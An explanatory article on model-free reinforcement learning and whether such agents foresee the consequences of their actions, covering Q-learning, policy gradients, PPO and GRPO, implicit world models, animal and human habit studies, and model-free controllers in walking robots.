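# Model-free reinforcement learning and whether agents can foresee what their actions do

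## What makes a reinforcement learning agent model-free?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns what to do by trial and error from a numerical reward. Model-based methods use a description of how the world responds to actions, which either the designers wrote or the agent learned. Model-free methods learn which actions lead to reward without using such a description. A model-free agent can still become good at reaching rewards many steps away, which looks much like foresight, even though nobody designed any part of it to predict the effects of its actions. Whether it foresees anything depends partly on the agent and partly on what "model" means, since researchers use the word in several ways.

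### A robot and its charger

In a simple example, a small robot moves along a corridor of three cells, A, B and C, with a wall to the left of A and a charger to the right of C. The robot is the agent, and the corridor with its wall and charger is the environment. The *state* is the environment's current situation, which here is the cell the robot occupies. At each step the robot takes an *action*, left or right. The environment then moves to a new state and the robot receives a *reward*, which is 1 for arriving at the charger, where the run ends, and 0 for anything else.

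The *transition function*, written P(s'|s,a), is the probability that the world moves to state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. On a dry floor, each probability is 0 or 1, and going right from B always leads to C. On a wet floor, the wheels might spin one time in five, so that P(C|B, right) is 0.8 and P(B|B, right) is 0.2. The transition function is a property of the corridor, whether or not the robot has a copy of it.

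The robot must have a *policy*, the rule (usually a neural network) that maps its observations to an action or to probabilities over actions. An observation gives the robot less information than the state would, since a real robot gets a camera image without a label that reads "cell B". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) therefore defines the policy over the whole history of observations and past actions.

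The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards multiplied by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.9, the charger is worth 1 if the next action reaches it, 0.9 if the action after that does, and 0.81 one step later still. The *value* of a state is the return that the agent expects from there under its policy. A *Q-value* attaches to a state and an action together: it is the return the agent expects if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards. For the dry corridor, and a policy that always heads right, the numbers come out like this:

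| Cell | Action | Next cell | Q-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | left | A (wall) | 0.729 |
| A | right | B | 0.81 |
| B | left | A | 0.729 |
| B | right | C | 0.9 |
| C | left | B | 0.81 |
| C | right | charger | 1 |

A model-based robot has the "next cell" column. From B, it can work out that going left leads to A, three moves from the charger, while going right leads to C, one move away. It compares the two and goes right. This is *planning*, which means choosing an action by forming possible courses of action and comparing their predicted consequences.

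A model-free robot can store the Q-value column and nothing else. In B, it compares 0.729 with 0.9 and also goes right, but its calculation doesn't involve cell C. The robot can learn these values by trial and error alone, as in Q-learning, or it can skip them and adjust its policy directly, as in policy gradient methods.

"Model-free" describes what designers built an agent to learn and store, and we can infer little from it about how well the agent behaves. What the agent stores still depends on the consequences of its actions, so the Q-values in the table would be different if the corridor were different. But each Q-value combines where the action leads with how much reward lies beyond, and no separate entry records which cell comes next.

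Some theorists instead define model-free algorithms by their memory use. A corridor of 100 cells with two actions needs 200 Q-values, whereas a full table of transition probabilities needs 20,000 entries, one for each combination of cell, action and next cell. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its definition on this difference, counting an algorithm as model-free if it needs substantially less memory than a full model, however much experience it has gathered. This test suits tables better than neural networks, because a compact network that predicts the next camera image can be far smaller than any full table of probabilities, yet most people would still call it a model.

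The distinction goes back to control engineering. *Indirect* adaptive control estimates a model of a system from data and then derives a control rule from it. *Direct* adaptive control adjusts the rule without forming a model. Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991), in *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, classed reinforcement learning as direct, whereas almost all existing adaptive methods for optimal control were indirect. They favored the direct approach largely because an indirect method has to recompute its controls from the estimated model at every step, which takes a lot of computation for nonlinear systems. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* draws the same parallel using the newer names, model-free (direct) and model-based (indirect). By then, Sutton had proposed Dyna, a design that mixed the two.

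### Simulators, networks and world models

Engineers seldom let an untrained robot loose in a real corridor. Trial and error on a physical machine is slow and expensive, and it can break things, so a great deal of training happens in a simulator, where (as Zhu notes) trials can run in parallel and start again from scratch at will. A simulator contains a transition function, often in the form of physics equations. This leads people to suppose that a robot trained in one must be model-based, which doesn't follow. If the simulator merely stands in for the corridor, returning the next observation and the reward after each action, then the robot learns from it exactly as it would have learned from the real thing, and its policy can be as model-free as any. When the robot ships, the simulator stays in the laboratory. (Where the simulated corridor differs from the real one, the robot's learned habits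 may fail, a problem that roboticists call the sim-to-real gap.)

The survey *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) distinguishes the two situations by the kind of access the algorithm has. A planner has reversible access: from cell B it can try "left", look at the result, return to B and try "right". A model-free learner typically has irreversible access and must carry on from wherever its last action took it, as people must in real life. In chess, a program can have either kind of access. It can learn only from games played under the rules, or it can also use the rules during its turn to search through possible continuations. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches this way, so many researchers class it as model-based even though nobody had to train its model.

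The "model" in "model-free" refers only to a model of the environment. In everyday usage, people also call any neural network a "model", and in that sense a model-free agent may consist entirely of one very large model. This broader usage is defensible because a policy network predicts an action, which is why Zhu describes a policy as an "action model".

A *world model*, in the sense that matters for foresight, is anything that approximates the transition function well enough to predict the next state from a state and an action. It may be a table, a set of equations or a neural network.

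### Training and acting

An agent can use a world model in training and then act without it. Dyna is the classic example. Sutton tested it in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming* on a maze of 6 by 9 cells, with a reward of 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere. The agent had a policy, a function that assigned values to states, and a world model that it learned as it went. For every real step, it also took k imaginary steps drawn from the world model, and it applied the same learning rule to both.

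With k at 0, the agent took no imaginary steps and was an ordinary trial-and-error learner. With k at 100, it generally found the best route by its fourth trip from start to goal, because it learned more from each trip. Halfway through the second trip, the agent without imaginary steps had worked out only the last move before the goal, while the one with 100 already knew which way to go in much of the maze.

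Yet Dyna doesn't look ahead when it acts. Sutton (1991), in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning and Reacting*, described its execution as fully reactive, with no planning between perception and action. The world model influences these actions only through the policy it helped train. Many recent systems similarly train a policy inside a learned model of the environment, then use that policy to pick actions directly. Once learning has stopped, an engineer could delete the part that predicts next states and the agent would behave just as before. Such an agent is model-based in training but selects actions with the same kind of computation as a model-free agent.

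An agent can also do the reverse, learning its values with a model-free rule but choosing its actions by planning. In *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?*, van Hasselt, Hessel and Aslanides (2019) trained an agent's Q-values by standard Q-learning in a small grid of four rooms, while the agent also learned a table of transitions. At each step, the agent used that table to search ahead to a fixed depth before consulting the Q-values. It reached the goal in fewer steps when it searched deeper. Whether this agent is model-free depends on whether the label refers to how it learns values or how it chooses actions.

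Among the standard model-free methods, DQN trains a network to estimate Q-values, while PPO and SAC train a policy network. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), all three typically act through a direct forward pass, in which the network maps an observation to an action without searching through hypothetical futures.

In training, though, DQN is a borderline case. It stores past transitions in a *replay buffer* and learns from samples of them. Each entry holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state, which is the kind of information a world model supplies. As van Hasselt and colleagues point out, for a state and action the agent has already met, the buffer may be indistinguishable from an accurate deterministic model. They add that DQN fits their template for model-based algorithms if one uses the word "model" loosely enough. They also count replay as planning, which they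 define broadly as any use of extra computation, without new data, to improve predictions or behaviour.

A replay buffer can't support planning in the narrower sense. It records only what has happened, and in a rich environment it will rarely contain the exact present state. When it does, it gives the one continuation that followed, with no easy way to generate alternatives. The robot could not use it to predict what would happen if it turned left here for the first time. Replay is also part of training, and the trained DQN agent needs only its network to act. Researchers mostly still call DQN model-free, which seems right, but the buffer shows that an agent can learn without a model and still keep a record of what led to what.

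### Explicit and implicit world models

The world models described so far are all *explicit*, meaning that designers supplied them or trained them as a separate part of the agent. An *implicit world model* is predictive knowledge of the world encoded in an agent's values, choices or activations (the numbers inside a network as it processes an input), even though no part of the agent was built to hold it.

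The corridor shows how this could come about. In the table of Q-values, 0.81 occurs twice, for going right from A and for going left from C, and both actions lead to B. Apart from the final move, each Q-value is 0.9 times the value of the next cell, and the three cells have different values. Somebody who knew the reward rule, the discount factor and the policy could therefore recover the whole "next cell" column from the Q-values, although the robot never stored it. This would no longer work if a second charger replaced the wall and the robot headed for whichever charger was nearer. Cells A and C would then have the same value, so going left and going right from B would both have a Q-value of 0.9, and nobody could tell from that number which way the robot would go.

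Saying that a model-free agent "has no world model" can therefore mean two things. The agent has no explicit model by definition, which anyone can confirm by reading its design. Whether it has an implicit model is an empirical question that can only be answered by examining the agent, and the answer may differ from one agent to another. Researchers have reported signs of implicit models, including map-like structures inside model-free agents trained to navigate.

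What would count as finding one depends on the definition, and here the literature disagrees. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, a "world model", propose a test on the inside of a network. Take the robot's camera network. The world w is the entire corridor, dust and lighting included. The camera turns it into an image α(w), and the early layers turn the image into activations f₁(α(w)). Now let φ be a simple description of the world, such as which cell the robot is in. The network contains a world model if some simple function g recovers that description from the activations, so that

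φ(w) = g(f₁(α(w))).

In practice, the function g is a *probe*, a small, often linear classifier that researchers train to read a specific piece of information from a network's activations. The probe needs to be simple because a complicated enough one could compute that information itself, even if the network had not.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. The model is *learned* only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the image. It is *emergent* only if no simple function could compute the description from the network's output. If the task was to report the cell, for example, finding the cell in the activations is unsurprising. The model is *causal* if the network's behaviour depends on it. Their example is a network that earlier researchers trained to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, in which one neuron tracked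 the reviewer's sentiment. When those researchers fixed the neuron at one value, the network wrote favourable text, and when they fixed it at another, the network wrote unfavourable text.

Li and colleagues' definition asks only whether the network represents the present state of the world, and deliberately leaves what actions do for later work. It is stricter in another respect, because they do not think a program that predicts every next position in tic-tac-toe from a lookup table usefully counts as having a model of the game, however accurate it is.

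Zhu's definition of a world model is much broader. It covers anything a system has learned about how its environment is laid out, what condition it is in or how it changes, as long as this helps the system to understand the environment, predict it or choose what to do. This includes a map, or a network that has watched videos and predicts the next frame. He also holds that agents often need to capture parts of the environment implicitly to make effective decisions, which would give most competent policies something of a world model. That generalisation is plausible, but the definition is so broad that we can't infer much from it about whether a given agent can tell where an action leads.

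Within the broad class, however, Zhu distinguishes a narrower one that is relevant to foresight: *action-conditioned* dynamics models, which predict the next observation from the history and the action the agent is about to take. A predictor without the action as an input averages over what people or machines did in its training data. Shown the robot in cell B, it might predict C because robots in the videos usually went right, and it would make no separate prediction for going left.

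These differences determine what an experiment can establish. If a probe reads "cell B" from the charger robot's activations, and the result passes all of Li and colleagues' tests, then the robot encodes where it is. Testing whether it also encodes where "left" would take it requires an experiment in which the action varies.

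## How can an agent learn what to do without learning what its actions lead to?

An agent can learn without a copy of the transition function because it gets a sample from that function each time it acts. When the robot goes right, the corridor determines where it ends up, and the learning rule only has to use the result. Q-learning uses the next state to correct a stored value. Policy gradient methods can instead learn from the rewards that followed an action. Neither needs to record which state came next.

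### From the Bellman equation to Q-learning

The *Bellman equation* relates the value of acting now to the values one step later. Write r for the reward on the way and γ for the discount factor, with s, a and s' as in the transition function. For an agent that will choose the best action at every later step,

Q(s,a) = Σ P(s'|s,a) × [r + γ max Q(s',a')].

The sum runs over every possible next state, and "max" picks the highest Q-value among the actions a' available there.

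Calculating the right-hand side requires the transition function P. But the right-hand side is an average, and an agent can estimate an average from samples without knowing the probabilities behind it, just as a gambler can estimate the average roll of a loaded die by rolling it many times.

Q-learning treats next states the same way. When the agent takes action a in state s, the world produces one next state s' with the right probability. The agent calculates the bracket for that single state, which gives a *target*, and moves its stored value part of the way towards it:

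Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + η × [r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)].

The learning rate η, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the value moves. The bracket now contains the *prediction error*, the gap between the target and the old value. Positive errors raise the value and negative ones lower it. They balance out when the stored value equals the average target, which is what the Bellman equation requires. *Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) explains that DQN belongs to the same family. DQN also estimates the average from samples, but it adjusts the weights of a network, whereas the simplest form of Q-learning adjusts one entry in a table.

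Suppose only cell B of the robot's corridor is wet, so going right from B reaches C with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the robot in B. Going right from C is worth 1. The target for going right from B is 0.9 when the wheels grip, and 0.9 times the robot's current value for B when they spin. The average target equals the current value when that value is 0.72/0.82, or about 0.878. The robot's estimate will settle near 0.878 if it keeps trying the action and its learning rate shrinks over time, although it never uses the probability 0.8 in its calculations. No one could recover the 0.8 from this value alone, because a dry floor and a charger reward of 0.976 would also produce 0.878.

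The update rule uses the next state only to look up a Q-value, which it then blends into the old value.

### Two worlds with the same Q-values

Take an agent that starts in state S and has two actions. Action a leads to state X and action b leads to state Y, and neither move pays anything. In X and in Y the only available action is "collect", which pays 10 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, the learning rate is 0.5, and all the values start at 0. If the agent keeps choosing a, its values develop like this:

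| Trips through X | Value of a at S | Value of collecting at X |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 6.19 | 9.38 |

The agent learns nothing about a on the first trip, because X still has a value of 0 when the agent arrives there. On the second trip, X is worth 5, so the target for a is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the value of a moves halfway to that target. After many trips by both routes, collecting is worth 10 in either place, and a and b are both worth 0.9 × 10 = 9.

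Now an engineer swaps the destinations, so that a leads to Y and b leads to X. The agent takes action a, arrives in Y and calculates a target of 0.9 × 10 = 9. The prediction error is 0. Every Q-value stays the same however long the agent continues, and nobody could tell from the table, before or after the swap, which action leads to X. A world model would have to change, because its entry for a would have been X, which is now wrong.

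This is *value equivalence*, where different transition functions give exactly the same values, so the values alone can't identify the correct one. It arises in ordinary problems, such as the corridor with a charger at each end. Letcher and colleagues point out that it also arises in a maze with a single goal and no randomness if some cells are equally far from the goal. Training on several goals can break such ties, and Letcher and colleagues have also worked out when values determine the transition function.

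The term "value equivalence" comes from research on model-based agents. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm and colleagues (2020) call two models value equivalent if both produce the same Bellman updates for a given set of policies and a given set of functions that assign values to states. They argue that a model with limited capacity should use it on what matters for values. They count MuZero, DeepMind's program that learned to plan in board games without being given the rules, among the principle's successes. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), models trained this way can outperform conventionally trained ones of the same capacity. So even an explicit world model may be designed to leave out parts of the world that make no difference to reward.

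The original world and the swapped one are equivalent in this sense only when X and Y have the same value. If both are worth 10, each action is worth 9 in either world. If X is worth 10 and Y is worth 0, the original world gives 9 for a and 0 for b, while the swapped world gives 0 for a and 9 for b. So we can test whether an agent has stored the difference between the worlds by changing the value of X or Y.

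### When an outcome loses its value

Suppose Y stops giving a reward. An experimenter puts the agent in Y without letting it pass through S, and lets it experience the lack of reward until its value for Y drops to 0. The experimenter then returns it to S.

A planner with an up-to-date value for Y looks up that b leads to Y and values b at 0.9 × 0 = 0 straight away, so it chooses a. The Q-learner still values both actions at 9 because it has not yet updated its value for b, so it may well choose b. If it does, the target is 0, and its value for b becomes 9 + 0.5 × (0 − 9) = 4.5. From then on it prefers a.

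The Q-learner had gone from S to Y many times and had learned that Y was now worthless. This was enough to make the right choice, but it could not combine the two facts because it had not stored the first, that it could get from S to Y.

In this example the agent wastes one trip, but it would waste more if Y were further away. If b led to an intermediate state W, and only W led to Y, the value of b would have started at 8.1. The first trip after the change would not have lowered it, because the value of W would still have been 9 when the agent arrived. The agent would have lowered the value of W only on leaving it, so the value of b would start to fall on the second trip.

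A Q-learner with a replay buffer, however, can lower its value for b without making the trip again. If it has kept the old record "in S, took b, got 0, arrived in Y" and trains on it again, the target uses the new, lower value of Y. Old records of Y paying 10 would have to be removed, or they would pull the value of Y back up. The buffer serves the same purpose here as a planner's world model, but only while training continues. An agent deployed with a frozen network and no buffer cannot update b's value this way.

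### Habits and planning in animals

Psychologists were using this test, called *outcome devaluation*, on rats before anyone applied the terms "model-free" and "model-based" to the results. Drummond and Niv (2020), in *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, trace the question behind the test to a dispute between the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Edward Tolman. Thorndike thought that reward strengthens a link between a situation and a response, but that the reward itself is not part of what the animal learns. Tolman thought that animals learn what their actions lead to.

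The experiment has three phases. A rat first learns to press a lever for food, over perhaps 4 daily sessions or as many as 15. Next, away from the lever, the experimenters make the food unappealing, for instance by letting the rat eat it and then injecting lithium chloride, which makes the rat feel ill. Finally, the rat can press the lever again but gets no food. The experimenters withhold the food because a rat that earned it could learn from that experience to stop pressing, as the Q-learner did after one trip to Y. Any difference in pressing between these rats and rats whose food the experimenters left alone must therefore come from what the rats learned before this test.

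Thorndike and Tolman both described something real. After moderate training, rats press the lever much less once the food has lost its value, but after extensive training they keep pressing. Researchers call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second *habitual*.

Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) made the link to reinforcement learning in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*. They proposed that the brain contains two controllers. One is model-based, which means it learns a tree of states and searches it. The other *caches*, which means it stores a single number for the long-run value of each action, as Q-learning does. In their model, even if the animal knows that an outcome's worth has changed, the cached value stays the same until the animal tries the action again. Drummond and Niv explain that a cached value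 sums rewards from many future states, and the animal hasn't stored the separate amounts, so it can't adjust for the one that changed.

Daw and colleagues proposed that the brain uses both tree search and caching because each is more accurate in different circumstances. Tree search makes better use of scarce experience, because one observation can immediately affect the estimated value of every action that leads to that state. But each step of search adds some error. Caching learns slowly, because each update passes value information back only one step, but the stored values then take almost no computation to use. The researchers suggested that the brain tracks how uncertain each method's estimates are and acts on the more certain one.

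They simulated this arrangement on a task in which a rat presses a lever and then enters a food magazine. Tree search dominated at first, but the cache took over the lever press after long training. Tree search kept control of entering the magazine, which is only one step from the food, as it seems to in rats. When the simulated animal had two actions that led to different foods, tree search kept control of the lever as well, because the same amount of experience had to cover more possibilities. Extensively trained rats in that situation also remain sensitive to devaluation.

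Evidence from brain lesions also fits the account. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, which the account associates with caching, stay sensitive to devaluation despite long training. Damage to the prelimbic cortex, which it associates with planning, makes even moderately trained rats insensitive to devaluation. Since each controller can apparently control behavior when the other is damaged, it's hard to explain the results with a single system that plans less with practice. But Daw and colleagues aimed to reproduce the qualitative pattern, not the exact response rates, and they described the evidence on magazine entry as less persuasive than the rest.

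In an experiment by Bernard Balleine and colleagues, hungry rats learned to press a lever and then pull a chain for food. Drummond and Niv report that when the rats were tested while full, they kept pressing the lever but pulled the chain much less. On Daw and colleagues' account, the rats relied on a cached value when pressing the lever but looked ahead when pulling the chain.

### Is the division as clean in people?

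The shift from goal-directed action to habit has been much harder to show in people. One experiment, by Tricomi and colleagues, found it after three days of training on a task with food rewards, but three later studies failed to replicate the result. Some of the researchers who ran the later studies suggested that the task creates habits within a day, so further training would make no difference.

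In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) found a simpler explanation, which is that participants who have eaten their fill of a snack may still want to earn more of it for later. So the researchers used money instead of snacks, and devalued one outcome by making it cost the participant money. Among 107 students, training for three days produced no more habit-like behaviour than training for one. Most of the students adjusted their behaviour. The devaluation tended to have been less effective for those who didn't, and the researchers found the same relationship when they reanalysed data from two of the earlier studies. If they are right, much of what looked like habit in those studies was people pursuing something they still wanted.

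Some evidence points the other way. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (Gera, Barak and Schonberg, 2023) moved the experiment onto participants' own phones, with a game in which they searched for gold worth real money. On the third day for one group and the tenth for two others, the game told them that their warehouse was full, so further gold was worthless. Participants with longer training cut back less, but the groups did not differ significantly in the share of people who stopped entirely or in an index of how far each individual had adapted. A test of the causal link, in which responding starts to prevent the reward, has not supported the finding either (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025, *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*).

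Another experiment, the *two-step task*, is designed to distinguish the two kinds of learning by how people choose after a rare event. The participant chooses between two options, each of which usually leads to its own second stage but occasionally leads to the other option's stage. Suppose someone picks option 1, lands by chance in the stage that normally follows option 2, and wins a reward there. A model-free learner becomes more likely to repeat option 1 because a reward followed it, whereas a planner switches to option 2 because it leads to the rewarded stage more reliably. Most studies have found that human participants show a mixture of both patterns.

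In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), Hare and Feher da Silva traced much of that mixture to confusion about the task. When they replaced abstract instructions with a story about physical causes and effects, the signs of model-free learning nearly disappeared. They also showed by simulation that a planner with a mistaken model of the task can look like a mix of planner and model-free learner. Their commentary *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?* explains that they had set out to study habits, and changed the instructions only because their first results made no sense under either theory. An earlier paper, *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* (2019), used its own variant of the task and instead concluded that people do use model-free learning, and that they also plan with whole sequences of actions as units.

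More recent work questions whether human learning involves cached values at all. In Sensorimotor AI's *RL Debates 5* (2025), the psychologist Anne Collins argued that working memory, combined with a slow habit process that ignores outcomes, can imitate reinforcement learning without computing any values. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026) fitted flexible neural-network models to a large set of human choices and found that successful models needed memory variables that tracked rich representations of the past. They concluded that their results call into question all models that update a single reward prediction step by step. Nathaniel Daw, who was first author on the 2005 account, co-wrote the paper.

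This affects how much one can infer from a devaluation test, but not what Q-learning does, which is a matter of arithmetic. *Beyond dichotomies in reinforcement learning* (Collins and Cockburn, 2020) lists ways the test can mislead in both directions. A planner may fail it because it has the wrong model, hasn't updated its goal, or made a mistake while searching.

A model-free agent may also pass the test. If a lamp at S is on when Y gives a reward and off when it doesn't, a Q-learner trained under both conditions learns separate Q-values for "S with the lamp on" and "S with the lamp off". It then stops choosing b as soon as the lamp goes off, although it still has no record that b leads to Y. Collins and Cockburn also mention the *successor representation*, in which an agent learns how often it can expect to visit each later state after an action. It calculates the action's value by multiplying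 those expected visits by the current rewards, so a change in Y's reward takes effect immediately. But if an engineer swapped X and Y, the agent would have to relearn its expected visits. These expected visits summarize where its actions lead under its present policy, which is more than a Q-value contains and less than a full transition function.

For the same reason, "goal-directed" is a poor synonym for "model-based" when describing machines. A reply to the forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* cites OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, model-free systems that play video games and still seem to pursue goals. Another example in that discussion is an agent that gets out of a simple maze by keeping its right hand on the wall. It reliably reaches the exit, though it's hard to find a model of the maze in it.

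### Policy gradients

Q-learning uses the next state to compute a target for its value estimates. A *policy gradient* method can do without values altogether. It makes actions more or less likely according to the return that followed them, and this can be shown mathematically to work without a transition function.

Let θ stand for the policy's parameters, such as the weights of its network, and π(a|s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s. One run through the environment, a *trajectory*, is a sequence of states and actions. Its probability p is a product in which the agent and the world take turns:

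p = P(s₀) × π(a₀|s₀) × P(s₁|s₀,a₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × P(s₂|s₁,a₁) × …

Training should increase J, the average return. If R is the return of a trajectory, then J = Σ p × R, summed over all possible trajectories. The *gradient* ∇J is the direction in which a small change to θ increases J fastest. For any given trajectory R is fixed, so only p changes with θ:

∇J = Σ ∇p × R = Σ p × ∇log p × R.

The second step uses the rule that ∇log p equals ∇p divided by p. This puts p back in front of each term, which turns the sum into an average over trajectories. The agent can estimate this average by acting and seeing what happens, as Q-learning does with its targets.

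Taking the logarithm also turns the product into a sum:

log p = log P(s₀) + Σ log π(aₜ|sₜ) + Σ log P(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ).

At this point the transition probabilities drop out. The gradient measures how each term changes when θ changes, and adjusting the weights of the robot's network does nothing to the floor of the corridor. The terms containing P therefore have a gradient of zero, which leaves

∇J = average of [R × Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ)].

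An agent with no world model has access to everything inside the bracket: the return it got and how its action probabilities change with its weights. The transition function still matters because it determines how often each trajectory occurs, but the agent can learn from those trajectories without representing the function. In practice, designers usually credit each action only with the rewards that came after it. This builds in one fact about consequences, that actions can't affect the past.

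Suppose a policy has two actions and one adjustable preference for each. It turns preferences into probabilities by raising e to the power of each preference and dividing each result by their sum. With both preferences at 0, each action has a probability of 0.50. The agent tries the first action and gets a reward of 1. The gradient of that action's log-probability is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 for its own preference and −0.50 for the other. With a step size of 1, the preferences become 0.50 and −0.50, and the probability of the first action rises to 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73.

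The agent now takes the rewarded action more often, but it has learned nothing about how the action led to the reward or what else the action did.

### PPO and GRPO

Without modification, this rule is crude. In state S, for example, a and b are equally good. If the policy starts at 50–50 and the agent happens to try a first, it gets a return of 9, and with the same step size the preferences become 4.5 and −4.5. The probability of a jumps to 0.9999. The agent will then hardly ever try b again, only because it tried a first.

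*Proximal policy optimization*, or PPO, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2017, deals with this by training a second network, the *critic*, to estimate the value of each state. The policy learns from the *advantage*, which is roughly the return minus the critic's estimate, so an action becomes more likely only if it did better than expected. If the critic has learned that the value of S is 9, a return of 9 after action a gives an advantage of 0 and leaves the policy unchanged. Subtracting the estimate doesn't bias the gradient, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so pushing up every action by the same amount cancels out on average.

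The critic doesn't predict the next state either. PPO usually calculates the advantage from prediction errors of the form r + γV(s') − V(s), where V is the critic's estimate of a state's value. The next state, s', is again used only to look up its value. In the X and Y example, the critic's estimates are 9 for S and 10 for each of the other two states, and swapping the destinations would leave all three unchanged.

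PPO also *clips* its updates. It uses each batch of experience for several rounds of learning, and in each round it compares the new probability of an action with the probability the action had when the agent collected the batch. Call the new probability divided by the old one ρ and the advantage A. PPO maximises the average of

min[ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A],

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits and ε is often 0.2. If an action had a probability of 0.50 and a positive advantage, the policy gains nothing further from raising it beyond 0.60. If the advantage was negative, it gains nothing from pushing the probability below 0.40. This limit is soft, because one large step can still overshoot, but it removes the incentive to bet everything on a few lucky trials.

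*Group relative policy optimization*, or GRPO, keeps the clipping but drops the critic. Researchers at DeepSeek introduced it in 2024 for training language models. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward, then dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards are spread. Suppose four answers earn 1, 0, 0 and 1. The average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Training makes the two successful answers more likely and the other two less likely. If all four had earned the same reward, the model would have learned nothing from them.

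In its usual form, GRPO gives every part of an answer the same advantage, so a pointless detour in a successful answer is reinforced as much as the step that solved the problem. Over many groups, the reinforcement of detours should tend to cancel out, since they appear in failed answers too. With enough attempts to compare, GRPO can therefore favor the steps that help without predicting what any single step would do.

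### What training leaves in the agent

Most of the machinery in these methods exists only to produce updates, and designers can discard it when training ends.

| Method | How training uses the next state | What chooses actions after training |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | To look up a value for the target | The Q-values, usually by picking the highest |
| Basic policy gradient | As the next input to the policy | The policy |
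| PPO | As the next input, and to look up a value from the critic | The policy, without the critic |
| GRPO | As the next input | The policy, without the group of comparison answers |

A policy can contain even less information about outcomes than a table of Q-values. The Q-learner's two 9s show how much reward to expect at S, but a 50–50 policy would be the same if X and Y each gave a reward of 1,000.

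In the devaluation test, the experimenter puts a basic policy gradient agent into Y, where it now collects nothing. Its policy doesn't change, because "collect" is the only action there and already has a probability of 1. Back at S, the agent takes b as often as before. Its first unrewarded trip from S doesn't change the policy either, because the update multiplies the gradient by a return of 0. The agent drifts away from b only because a still earns reward. A PPO agent learns faster because its critic still values S at 9, so an unrewarded trip has an advantage of −9 and lowers the probability of b. But this correction also requires the agent to make the trip, and it can't happen if the designers have frozen the policy and removed the critic.

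These examples all use a separate entry for each state. A neural network uses the same weights for many states, so what it learns in Y can improve or worsen what it does in S. Its inner layers may also come to hold an implicit world model if that helps it estimate values or choose well, although the update rules don't require one.

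## Which deployed agents are model-free, and why were they built that way?

Most of the reinforcement learning agents that companies have described in commercial use are model-free. They help robots walk, choose videos, bid for advertising space and reorder stock. Each agent typically handles one narrow decision inside a larger system, and other parts of that system may use equations or forecasts to predict the future.

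### Walking robots

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (Tang, Abbatematteo and colleagues, 2024) grades robot systems on six levels, from those tested only in simulation to those in commercial products. It describes four-legged walking as one of the mature areas, but learned urban driving had not got beyond simulation and strictly confined field tests.

The Swiss company ANYbotics makes ANYmal, a four-legged robot that inspects industrial plants. The version launched in 2019 missed its performance requirements, and the company then adopted reinforcement learning software from ETH Zurich, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Robot dog ANYmal gains momentum*. In the current process, which ANYbotics' *Superior Robot Mobility* describes, a simulated robot goes through millions of variations, and engineers transfer the best policy to a physical robot, test it and send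 it to the whole fleet. The policy replaces an optimization that would otherwise run while the robot walks. The company claims the learned controller is much more robust on difficult ground but gives no figures.

ANYmal's training does involve prediction. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *From Robot to Colleague*, the company adds learned models of the robot's actuators, the motors that move its joints, to a physics simulator. Each model predicts how a motor will respond to a command, so it approximates a small part of the transition function. These models are part of the simulator and the robot doesn't need them to walk, though a strict reader could call the training partly model-based.

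Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, combines a learned policy with a predictive controller. It originally relied on *model predictive control*, which uses equations of motion to predict the robot's future states and picks the action with the best predicted result. According to Boston Dynamics' *Starting on the Right Foot with Reinforcement Learning*, Spot evaluated dozens of these predictions in less than a millisecond, each with its own sequence of steps, and acted on the one with the highest score. The company later trained a policy in more than a million simulations with varying stairs, friction and terrain. In version 4.0 of Spot's software, this policy handles the part of the strategy that engineers found hard to program, and a predictive controller does the rest. Neither company names its learning algorithm. Even if Spot's policy is model-free, the robot as a whole uses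 an explicit world model as it walks.

Researchers working on humanoid robots usually name the algorithm, and it is often PPO. *Load-Aware Locomotion Control for Humanoid Robots in Industrial Transportation Tasks* (2026) describes a policy for Tiangong 2.0 Pro, a 74 kg humanoid that carries boxes. The policy learned from 4,096 simulations running in parallel on one graphics card. On the real robot, it acts 100 times a second without further training, while a separate controller moves the arms. *No More Marching* (2025) used PPO and the same number of simulated robots for Digit, a humanoid from Agility Robotics.

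*Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that only the policy network and a component that rescales its inputs were copied to the robot's computer after training. The robot can't directly measure how fast its body is moving, so the network receives a history of recent observations from which it can infer the speed. This history gives the network information about the present state, not a prediction of where each possible action would lead.

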